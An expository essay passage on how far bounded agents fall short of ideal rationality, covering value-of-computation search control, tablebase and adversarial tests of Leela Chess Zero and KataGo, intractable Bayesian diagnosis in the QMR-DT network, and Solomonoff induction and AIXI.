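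These advances have made programs far stronger. *PAWN* (2026) gives the original Stockfish an estimated Elo rating of 2,747 and Stockfish 18 a rating of 3,692. Under the standard Elo formula, which predicts scores from differences in rating, the original would score less than half a point in 100 games against Stockfish 18. But ratings only compare players with each other, so even a very high rating doesn't measure how far a program is from perfect play.

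### What one more computation is worth

Every simulation uses time that the program could have spent on another move or saved for later in the game. Around 1990, Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an action with an expected utility of its own. If $\hat{u}(a)$ is the program's current estimate for move $a$ and $\hat{u}_c(a)$ its estimate after computation $c$, the value of the computation is

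$$\mathrm{VOC}(c) = E\left[\max_a \hat{u}_c(a)\right] - \max_a \hat{u}(a) - \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

This form of the definition assumes that the estimates are unbiased, so that on average a computation neither raises nor lowers them.

Suppose move A has an estimated score of 0.60 and move B one of 0.50. Ten more seconds of computation on B would raise its estimate to 0.80 with probability 0.25 and lower it to 0.40 with probability 0.75. The program would switch to B if the estimate rose and keep A if it fell, for an average score of 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.65, which is 0.05 more than it expects from playing A immediately. If ten seconds on the clock are worth 0.01, the computation has a net value of 0.04, so the program should carry it out. Now suppose ten seconds on A would move its estimate to either 0.70 or 0.50, with equal probability. The program would learn more about A but would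 have no reason to switch, because A's estimate would still be at least as high as B's. The net value of this computation is therefore −0.01.

However, a program can go wrong by judging computations one at a time. Suppose a third move, C, also starts at 0.50. Searching C for ten seconds will give an estimate of either 0.58 or 0.42. Both are below A's 0.60, so the search seems worthless. But if the estimate rises to 0.58, another ten seconds will give either 0.78 or 0.38. The plan of searching C once, and then again if the first result is good, gains 0.045 on average, more than the 0.015 lost to the time it takes, but a program that looks only one computation ahead will never start it.

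Real programs make errors much like this one. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle with a forced checkmate that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, failed to find after searching 60 million positions. Leela spent 92.5 per cent of the search on a different first move. The winning line gives up material, and its advantage appears only once the search reaches the checkmate.

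A program could try to evaluate whole plans of computation. With 30 possible computations at each of ten steps, it would have about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> sequences to consider, just to choose among 30 moves. It would also need the probabilities in the example, such as the one-in-four chance that B improves. Estimating them takes time, so the program would have to judge the value of that computation too, and the same problem would recur at every level.

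Russell and Subramanian point out that if a program always chose the best possible sequence of computations within its time limit, it would usually play the same move as a perfectly rational player, because some short sequence generally happens to end on the best move. Like the metalevel-rational route planner, the program would need the answer before doing the computation.

A program can end the regress by following a fixed rule instead of deliberating about deliberation. AlphaZero's formula is such a rule. It takes a few arithmetic operations and directs the search well enough for superhuman play, but no one has proved that it picks the most valuable computation. Like the mail sorter's fixed list, the rule is justified by its performance over many decisions.

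### Leela Chess Zero against the tablebases

Tablebases contain the exact result of every position they cover, so researchers can use them to count a program's mistakes. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) had Leela choose one move in every distinct legal position from nine endgames with three or four pieces, except those where every move led to the same result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. In her master's thesis, Haque (2021) added a 1 per cent sample of a five-piece endgame, queen and rook against queen. The table gives the percentage of mistakes by Leela's strong network, first without search and then with increasing numbers of simulations.

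| Pieces | Positions tested | No search | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 54,031 | 0.0092 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 20.6 million | 0.2306 | 0.0034 | 0.0012 | 0.0004 |
| Five | 830,716 | 1.8573 | 0.0857 | 0.0516 | 0.0278 |

By this definition of a mistake, Leela matched the ideal exactly in three-piece positions with a short search. With 1,600 simulations, it made a mistake in about one in 230,000 four-piece positions and one in 3,600 five-piece positions. The extra piece may not be the only reason for the difference, since Haque chose the five-piece endgame partly because it contains difficult positions.

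A mistake can lose at most one point, so Leela's average loss in the five-piece sample was below 0.0003 points a move. This is very close to perfect play on positions drawn at random, but an opponent in a real game can steer towards difficult ones. Avoiding mistakes also doesn't guarantee a win. A program could preserve a winning position on every move without making progress, until the game ended under the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Haque and colleagues leave open how often this would happen.

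Search removed all the mistakes in four-piece positions where the result was only a few moves away. The remaining mistakes were in positions that required looking further ahead. More search sometimes led to a worse move temporarily. In one pawn endgame, the network ranked the winning move first before any search, but the search switched to a king move that only draws and still chose it after 1,600 simulations. The win depends on a long line in which both sides promote a pawn to a queen. Leela's search confirmed the win at about 2,200 simulations and settled on the right move from 2,700.

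Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the two programs' networks without search on a broader set of endgames. Stockfish's network made mistakes in 1.47 per cent of winning positions and 1.67 per cent of drawn ones, while Leela's made them in 1.32 and 1.07 per cent. With queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish's network made a mistake in about one winning position in 400. In 87 per cent of those mistakes, the pawn was under attack, and people rarely miss the chance to capture it. Someone who knew this could guess where to look for a mistake, even if they couldn't beat the full program.

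Go has no tablebases of this kind, but some endgames divide into areas that don't affect each other. An exact solver can analyse each area separately and combine the results, even when the solution is more than 60 moves long. Husna and Müller used such a solver to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on 22 published puzzles in which the side to move can win by half a point. With 100 visits (roughly equivalent to Leela's simulations), KataGo found a winning move 74 per cent of the time. As the search was increased in steps to 102,400 visits, its success rate first rose and then fell. In complete games against the solver from an easier set of positions, KataGo kept its win 90.8 per cent of the time.

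### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Most positions in chess and Go have no known solution, so researchers need other ways to find mistakes. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares Leela's evaluation of a position with its evaluation of the mirror image. If the two evaluations differ, at least one must be wrong. Researchers can also train an opponent solely to beat a particular program.

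In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary started with early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves in those games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass prevented this, and the adversary then lost all of 1,000 games. The researchers trained a second adversary against the corrected program. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's network badly misjudges such groups. It typically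 estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

With 4,096 visits a move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the second adversary won 97 per cent of games against it. Even with 10 million visits, which take over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. Amateurs can easily beat the adversary, because it doesn't play Go well in general.

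People can use the method too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving KataGo nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the ring to beat several other leading Go programs.

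Minimax guarantees that a perfect player who takes each colour equally often will average at least ½ point a game against any opponent. At 4,096 visits, KataGo averaged about 0.03 against the adversary, so it fell at least 0.47 points a game short of perfect play, although its shortfall against ordinary opponents may be very small. A claim that a program nearly matches the ideal therefore has to specify the set of environments, and in a game the environment includes the opponent.

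### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences, training new adversaries against each defended program.

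| Defence | New adversaries' win rates |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | 91% at 512 visits; 65% at 4,096 |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The 91 per cent came from a new attack in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The other attacks in the table all used rings. Training repeatedly against new attacks helped. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won 4 per cent at 4,096, but another adversary still won 42 per cent at 65,536.

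The fourth defence tested a possible explanation for the weakness. KataGo's developer had suggested that its network might misjudge large groups because it is convolutional, meaning that it analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and it had the same weakness. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that trains only against copies of itself may rarely encounter the positions it misjudges.

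A Go expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand. To human players, the different rings look similar and are about equally easy to defend against. But a program that had learned to handle one kind often lost to the next kind.

### Errors that a weaker player can predict

People had used KataGo as a training partner since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its misjudgment of rings before their work. Those users could not have predicted this kind of error. After 2022, any competent player who had studied the method could predict that KataGo would misjudge a ring, even without being able to match its play in normal positions. The error became predictable because observers knew more, with no change in KataGo's playing strength. A program can therefore be superhuman on average and still make errors that weaker players can predict.

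Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be a favourable case for a defender, because the programs play far better than people, an attacker can make only a limited set of legal moves, and the weakness is easy to explain to a beginner. They expect robustness to be harder to achieve in more open settings, where there are more ways to attack.

Some features of Go also make attacks easier. The researchers could play as many games as they had the resources for against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and every game had a clear winner. Their adversaries could also consult KataGo's network at will. An attacker who had only a few attempts, or whose target learned from each defeat, might do much worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. One clear case refutes the claim that high average performance guarantees robustness, but it doesn't show how common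 such weaknesses are in other systems. Tseng and colleagues suggest defending a program by updating it while an attacker is still looking for a weakness, but they did not test this.

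## Medical diagnosis, where approximate inference can be as hard as exact

Unlike a Go program, which has complete information about the board, a doctor must infer a patient's diseases from symptoms and test results. An ideal Bayesian would do this with Bayes' rule, but the exact calculation is often far too long. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) describes a vast literature on approximating it. On some problems, a limited agent can come close to the ideal Bayesian by accepting a slightly less accurate answer, but there are proofs that this doesn't work in general.

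### A network of diseases and findings

In Neyman's example, a disease affects 0.1 per cent of people, and a test is ten times as likely to be positive in people who have it as in people who don't. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1 per cent. A second positive test raises it to about 9 per cent if its errors are independent of the first test's, but leaves it at about 1 per cent if it always repeats the first test's result.

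A *Bayesian network* keeps track of such dependencies. It is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly. The variables with arrows into $X_i$ are its parents, and a table gives the probability of each value of $X_i$ for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \mathit{parents}(x_i))$$

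Inference means calculating the probability of some variables when we have observed others.

QMR-DT is a large network for internal medicine that links diseases to findings, which are symptoms, test results or anything else a doctor might observe. Researchers at Stanford built it from an earlier diagnostic program called Quick Medical Reference. According to *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model*, the underlying medical knowledge base took more than 25 person-years of work. Shwe and Cooper (1991), in *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network*, count 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows from diseases to findings. Later papers usually give about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings.

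Some findings have as many as 150 possible causes, and a full table for one with 150 would need $2^{150}$ rows. QMR-DT avoids this with a rule called the noisy-OR. Each disease that is present has its own chance of causing the finding, independently of the others, and the finding is absent only if none of them causes it. Suppose influenza causes fever with probability 0.8 and a kidney infection causes it with probability 0.5. A patient with both has no fever with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

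The direct way to apply Bayes' rule is to add up the probabilities of all combinations of diseases. With 600 diseases there are $2^{600}$ combinations, or about 4 × 10<sup>180</sup>. Shwe and Cooper calculated that even for 534 diseases, a machine doing 100 billion multiplications a second would need more than 10<sup>144</sup> years.

### Why positive findings are expensive

Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have influenza and 5 per cent have a kidney infection, independently. If a patient has no fever, both diseases become less likely, and a program can update each probability without considering the other disease. If the patient has a fever, the probability of influenza rises to 78 per cent and that of a kidney infection to 26 per cent. But if a test then confirms influenza, the probability of a kidney infection falls back below 6 per cent, because influenza already explains the fever.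 A positive finding therefore makes the probabilities of all the diseases that could have caused it depend on one another.

Heckerman, in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (1989), found a way to calculate with positive findings by using only absent ones. For two findings,

$$P(f_1^+, f_2^+) = 1 - P(f_1^-) - P(f_2^-) + P(f_1^-, f_2^-)$$

where + means present and − absent. The formula starts with all patients, subtracts those who lack each finding, and adds back those who lack both, because it has subtracted them twice. Every probability on the right is now a simple product with one factor for each disease. If $p_i$ is the prior probability of disease $i$ and $c_{if}$ its chance of causing finding $f$, the probability that every finding in a set $S$ is absent is

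$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[ p_i \prod_{f \in S} (1 - c_{if}) + (1 - p_i) \right]$$

For fever, this gives 0.92 × 0.975 = 0.897.

Heckerman called the method Quickscore. Its answers are exact, and each extra negative finding adds only a little work. But it needs a term for every subset of the positive findings, so each extra positive finding doubles the number of terms. Twenty positive findings require about a million terms, and 60 require about 10<sup>18</sup>.

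On a Macintosh II, Quickscore typically handled nine positive findings in less than a minute. Jaakkola and Jordan (1999), in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, used a faster computer and 48 difficult cases from medical conferences. Only four had 20 or fewer positive findings, and Quickscore solved these in an average of 27 seconds. The median case had 36 positive findings and the largest had 61. If the time doubles with every finding, the median case would take about six weeks and the largest several million years. Jaakkola and Jordan's estimate of an average of 50 years per case is lower than this doubling implies, but still far too long for the method to be practical.

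Quickscore can handle a patient with 15 positive findings but not one with 60. When time is short, it can process the most important findings first and report conclusions based on those. This makes it an anytime method, but its early answers ignore the findings it has not yet processed.

### Approximations that worked on hard cases

Jaakkola and Jordan used a different shortcut. If the diseases present make a total contribution of $x$, a finding is present with probability $1 - e^{-x}$. The logarithm of this curve bends downwards, so every tangent line lies above it:

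$$\log(1 - e^{-x}) \le \xi x - f^*(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is the slope of the tangent and $f^*(\xi)$ is a constant that depends on the slope. The right-hand side is a straight line in $x$, so it splits into a separate factor for each disease, as a negative finding does. Their program uses tangents for the findings where this approximation does the least harm and treats the rest exactly. With 12 findings treated exactly, it took 0.85 seconds on the four cases that Quickscore had solved in 27 seconds, and its probabilities for the most likely diseases were close to the exact ones.

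Shwe and Cooper wrote a program that repeatedly draws a random combination of diseases and weights it by how probable the patient's findings would be given exactly those diseases. A disease's estimated probability is its share of the total weight. As it runs, the program shifts its draws towards diseases that are turning out to be likely. They tested it on two patients with 51 and 50 positive findings. No exact answers were available, so they compared 16-hour runs with 64-hour runs of the same method. For the 20 most likely diseases, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.97. Without the shift towards likely diseases, they fell to 0.14 and 0.54.

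Shwe and Cooper were somewhat reassured when a version of the sampling method that started from different guesses reached similar results. This is good evidence that sampling worked for these two patients. But two runs of the same method can agree and both be wrong, so their agreement doesn't guarantee a limit on the error for the next patient.

### What NP-hardness rules out

Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. One of these is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe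 that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, although nobody has proved it.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. It is hard because a network can encode a logical formula (Huggins, 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*). For example, a network can encode "($a$ or $b$) and (not $a$ or $c$)" by setting each of the three variables with a fair coin flip and using further variables to compute whether the formula is true. Four of the eight possible outcomes make it true, so its probability is ½. If no outcome made it true, the probability would be 0. A program that could quickly calculate this probability for every network could therefore quickly solve satisfiability.

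How hard it is to approximate a probability depends on how we measure the error. If $p$ is the true probability, an estimate with absolute error $\epsilon$ lies between $p - \epsilon$ and $p + \epsilon$, while an estimate with relative error $\epsilon$ lies between $p/(1+\epsilon)$ and $p(1+\epsilon)$. If a disease has a probability of 0.001, an estimate of zero has an absolute error of only 0.001 but fails to meet any bound on relative error. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, sets out which combinations of error measure and problem parameters are hard.

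| Probability to estimate | Fixed absolute error | Fixed relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | Fast, by random sampling | NP-hard |
| After an observation | NP-hard for any error below ½ | NP-hard |

In the easy case, a program can simulate the whole network many times and count how often the event occurs. About 9,600 simulations give an estimate within 0.01 of the event's true probability 95 per cent of the time, however large the network is.

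Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation becomes NP-hard after an observation, even if we observe only one variable and no variable has more than three parents. Unless satisfiability has a fast solution, no fast method can guarantee a smaller error on every network than a program that always answers ½, which is never wrong by more than ½. Huggins adds that letting the program use random numbers and occasionally fail almost certainly doesn't help.

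A simple example shows why an observation makes such a difference. Coin flips set the 20 true-or-false variables of a formula, and an alarm sounds if the formula is true or if a separate event with probability 1/4<sup>20</sup> occurs. If the formula has a solution, the coins produce one with probability at least 1/2<sup>20</sup>, about a million times the probability of the separate event. Once the alarm sounds, the probability that the formula is true is therefore above 0.999999 if it has a solution and exactly 0 if it has none. An estimate of this probability that could be off by as much as 0.49 would still be enough to tell whether the formula has a solution.

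Random sampling fails here because the alarm almost never sounds, so nearly all the simulations are useless. Long lists of medical findings cause a similar problem. In Shwe and Cooper's first case, even the best combinations of diseases that the program sampled had only about a 10<sup>-44</sup> probability of occurring together with the patient's findings.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it means that no method is likely to be fast on every network, but it does not imply that hospital cases are among the difficult ones. Jaakkola and Jordan warn against concluding from hardness proofs that exact and approximate inference are "equally hard." They point out that engineers successfully approximate many problems about solids and fluids that nobody can solve exactly.

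### Networks that allow fast inference

Some restrictions make exact inference fast. In a chain of 600 yes-or-no variables, each depending only on the one before, a program can work along the chain, storing only two probabilities at each step. The calculation takes a few thousand multiplications instead of 2<sup>600</sup>.

*Treewidth* measures how far a network is from this simple structure. The program groups the variables into overlapping clusters that it can process like the links of a tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest cluster in the best such grouping, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with it. Kwisthout reports that exact inference is fast when treewidth is low and each variable has only a few possible values, and that general methods need low treewidth to be fast.

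QMR-DT has high treewidth because each positive finding puts all its possible causes into one cluster. In Jaakkola and Jordan's difficult cases, the largest cluster had a median of 151.5 variables, and a table for that many variables has more than 10<sup>45</sup> entries. Quickscore can do better when there are few positive findings because it uses the form of the noisy-OR, which doesn't affect treewidth.

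*An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) restricts the network's probabilities instead of its arrows. For each value of each variable, let $u$ be its highest probability under any combination of the parents' values and $l$ its lowest. The largest ratio $u/l$ in the network is its local variance bound, $B$. If a disease raises the chance of a finding from 0.1 to 0.5, the ratio is 5 for the finding's presence and 1.8 for its absence, so $B$ is 5. If a variable follows a strict logical rule, $l$ is 0 and $B$ is unbounded.

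When $B$ is limited and only a few variables have been observed, Dagum and Luby's random sampling method is fast and guarantees a small relative error with high probability. Kwisthout notes that for any $B$ above 1, approximation is NP-hard again if the number of observations is unlimited. Many weak clues can act like a certain one. For example, ten independent clues that each favour a hypothesis by two to one together favour it by 1,024 to one.

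QMR-DT's hard cases meet neither condition. In Heckerman's basic version, a finding is impossible unless the patient has a disease that causes it, so $B$ has no limit. The two patients in Shwe and Cooper's test each had more than 50 observed findings. Their program still seems to have worked, which suggests that these conditions are sufficient for fast approximation but not necessary.

### Whether approximation explains how minds cope

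Critics often object to cognitive scientists' Bayesian models of people because the calculations would take a brain too long. A common reply is that people only approximate the calculations, for instance by sampling. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue that this reply is inadequate because approximation is generally intractable too.

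Their example is the search for the most probable explanation, such as the most likely complete list of a patient's diseases. Finding it is NP-hard, and so is finding an explanation that is almost as probable, or one whose probability is at least $q$, for any $q$ between 0 and 1. Kwisthout (2015), in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, considers four meanings of "approximate" for a closely related problem and argues that all four are intractable in general. An approximate explanation may have nearly the highest probability, resemble the best one, rank among the best few, or have a good chance of being the best. As with the van's routes, two explanations with nearly equal probabilities may be very different.

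Kwisthout and colleagues accept that approximate programs often run quickly and give good answers, but argue that they do so only on a restricted set of problems, where some feature such as low treewidth makes the calculation easy. Anyone who proposes that people approximate Bayesian inference should therefore specify which problems people face and what makes those problems tractable.

This argument refutes the claim that approximation alone removes the difficulty, but it doesn't show that people or programs reason badly about the problems they meet. An agent can closely match the ideal over a given set of environments while failing badly on rare networks. Many decisions can also be made correctly without an accurate probability. If a doctor should treat any patient whose chance of infection is above 20 per cent, an estimate of 70 per cent leads to the same treatment as the correct figure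 of 90 per cent. But someone who claims a near match on these grounds needs evidence about which cases are common, and the evidence for QMR-DT's hard cases comes largely from comparisons with longer runs of a sampling program.

### When the model itself is wrong

Faster inference would not have corrected one error in Shwe and Cooper's first case. The patient had secondary pulmonary hypertension, high blood pressure in the lungs caused by another disease. The program assigned this diagnosis a probability of 0.00066 and primary pulmonary hypertension, which has no such cause, 0.99. Shwe and Cooper attributed the error to the network's assumption that diseases don't cause one another. The patient also had a narrowed heart valve, but the network had no arrow from that condition to secondary pulmonary hypertension.

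An ideal Bayesian would avoid this problem by giving some probability to every possible network. In *The Bounded Bayesian* (1992), Laskey studies an agent that can consider only two models at a time. The agent forecasts a series of events and learns the outcome after each forecast. It would like to average the forecasts of all the models in a large finite set, weighting each forecast by its model's probability, but it can't calculate that average.

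Laskey's agent makes each forecast with its current model and picks an alternative model at random. It then multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability it gave to all the events so far, and keeps the model with the higher result. Suppose the current model assigns a 50 per cent probability that a patient's rash is an allergy, and the alternative assigns 70 per cent but has only a third of the prior probability. The evidence must then favour the alternative by more than 3 to 1 for the agent to switch. If 7 of the first 10 patients have an allergy, the evidence favours the alternative by only 2.3 to 1, so the agent keeps its current model. If the count reaches 14 out of 20, the ratio is 5.2 to 1, and the agent switches when it compares the two again. Laskey compares this pattern, in which an agent holds on to a theory and then abruptly abandons it, to Thomas Kuhn's account of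 scientific revolutions.

If one of the models is correct and the agent keeps returning to every model, its forecasts eventually agree with those of the correct model. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, and Laskey acknowledges that real forecasters "cannot wait until infinity." QMR-DT's 534 diseases form 142,311 pairs, so an agent that tried linking one random pair at a time would need that many attempts on average to find the missing link between the valve disease and the high pressure in the lungs. A good rule for suggesting alternatives, perhaps based on which cases the current model gets wrong, would matter far more than the guarantee of eventual agreement.

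The agent must also remember everything it has observed so that it can test each new model on all the data. Laskey suggests that it could instead choose among advisers who each keep a record of their own forecasts. A second version of the agent compares two models only on events that occur during a trial period, and forgets earlier events. This version never stops switching between models. If the true rate of allergy is 70 per cent and the two models have equal priors, a trial of 10 patients favours the wrong model 35 per cent of the time. A trial of 100 patients reduces this to about 2 per cent, but an agent that starts with a bad model must then keep it for much longer.

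If every model in the set is wrong, the agent with full memory can at best settle on the one whose forecasts have the highest average score, where a forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the set contains only networks in which diseases never cause one another, the chosen network would still lack any link from one disease to another.

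## Solomonoff induction and AIXI, which no program can carry out

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor, now called Solomonoff induction, that avoids this limitation of Laskey's agent because its set of models contains every pattern that a program can produce. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, extended the idea from prediction to action in 2000 and called the resulting agent AIXI. Both have exact definitions, and some researchers treat them as the ideal for learning and acting in an unknown world. The van's first program would have finished after 38,500 years, but no computer, however fast or large, can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI.

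### A prior over every program

Solomonoff induction predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, which can encode anything that a computer can store. The definition starts from a universal machine $U$, a computer that can imitate any other if it has the right program. A program $p$ is also a string of 0s and 1s, and $|p|$ is its length in bits. The universal prior $M(x)$ is the probability that $U$ prints a string beginning with $x$ when coin flips supply the program. Coin flips produce any particular program with probability $2^{-|p|}$, so

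$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, which gives simple explanations a head start. If $x1$ is the string $x$ followed by a 1, the predicted probability that the next digit is 1 is

$$M(1 \mid x) = \frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}$$

Suppose for the moment that there are only three hypotheses, and that the first five digits are 10101.

| Hypothesis | Length | Starting weight | Weight after 10101 |
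|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/16 × 1/32 = 1/512 |
| Alternate, starting with 1 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/32 |

After the first digit, "always 1" has four times the weight of either of the others, but the second digit rules it out. From the second digit on, "fair coin" loses half its weight with each digit and "alternate" loses none, so after five digits "alternate" has 16 times the weight of "fair coin". The probability that the next digit is 0 is 16/17 + 1/17 × 1/2, or about 97 per cent.

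A machine with fixed rules can represent a fair coin by using a 4-bit instruction to print the rest of the program. To print 10101, the program must contain those five digits after the instruction, which makes nine bits in all and gives the same weight of 1/512.

The full prior also includes programs such as "alternate for five digits, then print only 1s", which fits the data perfectly too. If the change of pattern takes ten more bits to specify, this program has about a thousandth of the weight of "alternate".

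### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Let $\mu$ be the process that really produces the digits, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities on $U$. Solomonoff proved that the total expected squared error of the predictions is finite. In the form that *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} E_\mu\!\left[\big(M(0 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu)$$

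Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the digits before the $t$th, and $E_\mu$ averages over the strings that $\mu$ might produce. If the shortest program for $\mu$ has 100 bits, the total is at most 34.7. So on average, fewer than 3,500 predictions will differ from the true probability by more than 0.1, even if the digits go on forever.

The proof uses a property called dominance, which *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* states as $M(x) \ge w_\mu\, \mu(x)$ for every string $x$. The weight $w_\mu$ is about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, because the shortest program for $\mu$ is one of the programs in the sum. The total logarithmic score of $M$ is therefore at most $K(\mu) \ln 2$ worse than that of $\mu$, however long the data run. This is the same score that ranks the models of Laskey's agent. A forecast that misses the true probability by $d$ loses at least $2d^2$ of that score on average, which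 gives the factor of ½.

For digits that follow a fixed rule, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a similar bound on the total probability that the predictor assigns to wrong digits. For a 5-bit rule such as "alternate", the bound is 3.47. In the three-hypothesis example, the actual total is about 1.28, most of it from the second digit, when "always 1" still had the highest probability.

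The theorem requires the process to be computable, but the process need not be simple, and the trials need not be independent or alike. No ordinary statistical model has a guarantee this broad.

However, the bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur. They may all fall in the period when the agent has to act, and no general method computes $K(\mu)$, so the agent can't tell how many are still to come. The bound also depends on the choice of $U$. By an invariance theorem, switching machines changes $K(\mu)$ by at most the length of the program that one machine needs to imitate the other, which doesn't grow with the data. But if that program is 1,000 bits long, the bound can rise by 347, which matters a great deal to an agent with only a hundred observations, even though it makes no difference in the long run.

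Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, use a small example to show how the choice of code determines the probabilities assigned to objects. A box holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the first digit of the code separates fruit from vegetables and a second separates the fruits, the carrot gets a probability of ½ and each fruit gets ¼. If each object has its own letter in a three-letter alphabet, each gets ⅓. Both codes give their own symbols equal weight, and nothing in the theory favours one code over the other.

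### How AIXI chooses

AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle $t$ it takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments, programs that take in actions and return percepts. If $\nu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ returns the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ in response to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, AIXI's overall prediction is the weighted sum

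$$\xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

For an agent that lives for $m$ cycles, the choice in cycle $t$ is

$$a_t = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_t + \cdots + r_m)\, \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$$

The rule works backwards from the last cycle, as minimax does in chess. AIXI averages over everything that might happen, weighted by $\xi$, where minimax takes the opponent's best reply. An agent with no fixed lifetime multiplies each reward by a discount that shrinks over time, so the total stays finite.

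In the earlier chess position, the attack wins unless the opponent finds the refutation, and the queen trade draws. Suppose that only two environment programs fit the games so far, an 8-bit program in which the opponent always finds the refutation and a 10-bit program in which the opponent never does. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the attack is worth 0.2 and AIXI chooses the trade, which is worth 0.5. If later games are 16 times as likely under the 10-bit program, the attack is worth 0.8 and AIXI attacks.

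### Priors that keep AIXI from learning

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that the invariance of Solomonoff induction does not carry over to AIXI. A predictor sees the next digit whatever it forecast, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. As a result, some universal machines make AIXI behave disastrously, and no amount of experience is guaranteed to correct this.

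Their main example is the dogmatic prior. Pick any computable policy, such as always pulling lever A. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows the policy, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The new prior mixes the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the relative weights are 91 per cent for $\nu$ and 9 per cent for $\xi$. While the agent keeps pulling lever A, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so the evidence never shifts those weights. Deviating is worth at most 0.09, because it yields no reward under $\nu$. If AIXI expects an average reward of 0.2 from lever A, it will pull lever A for as long as that expectation lasts, even if lever B would give a reward of 1 every time.

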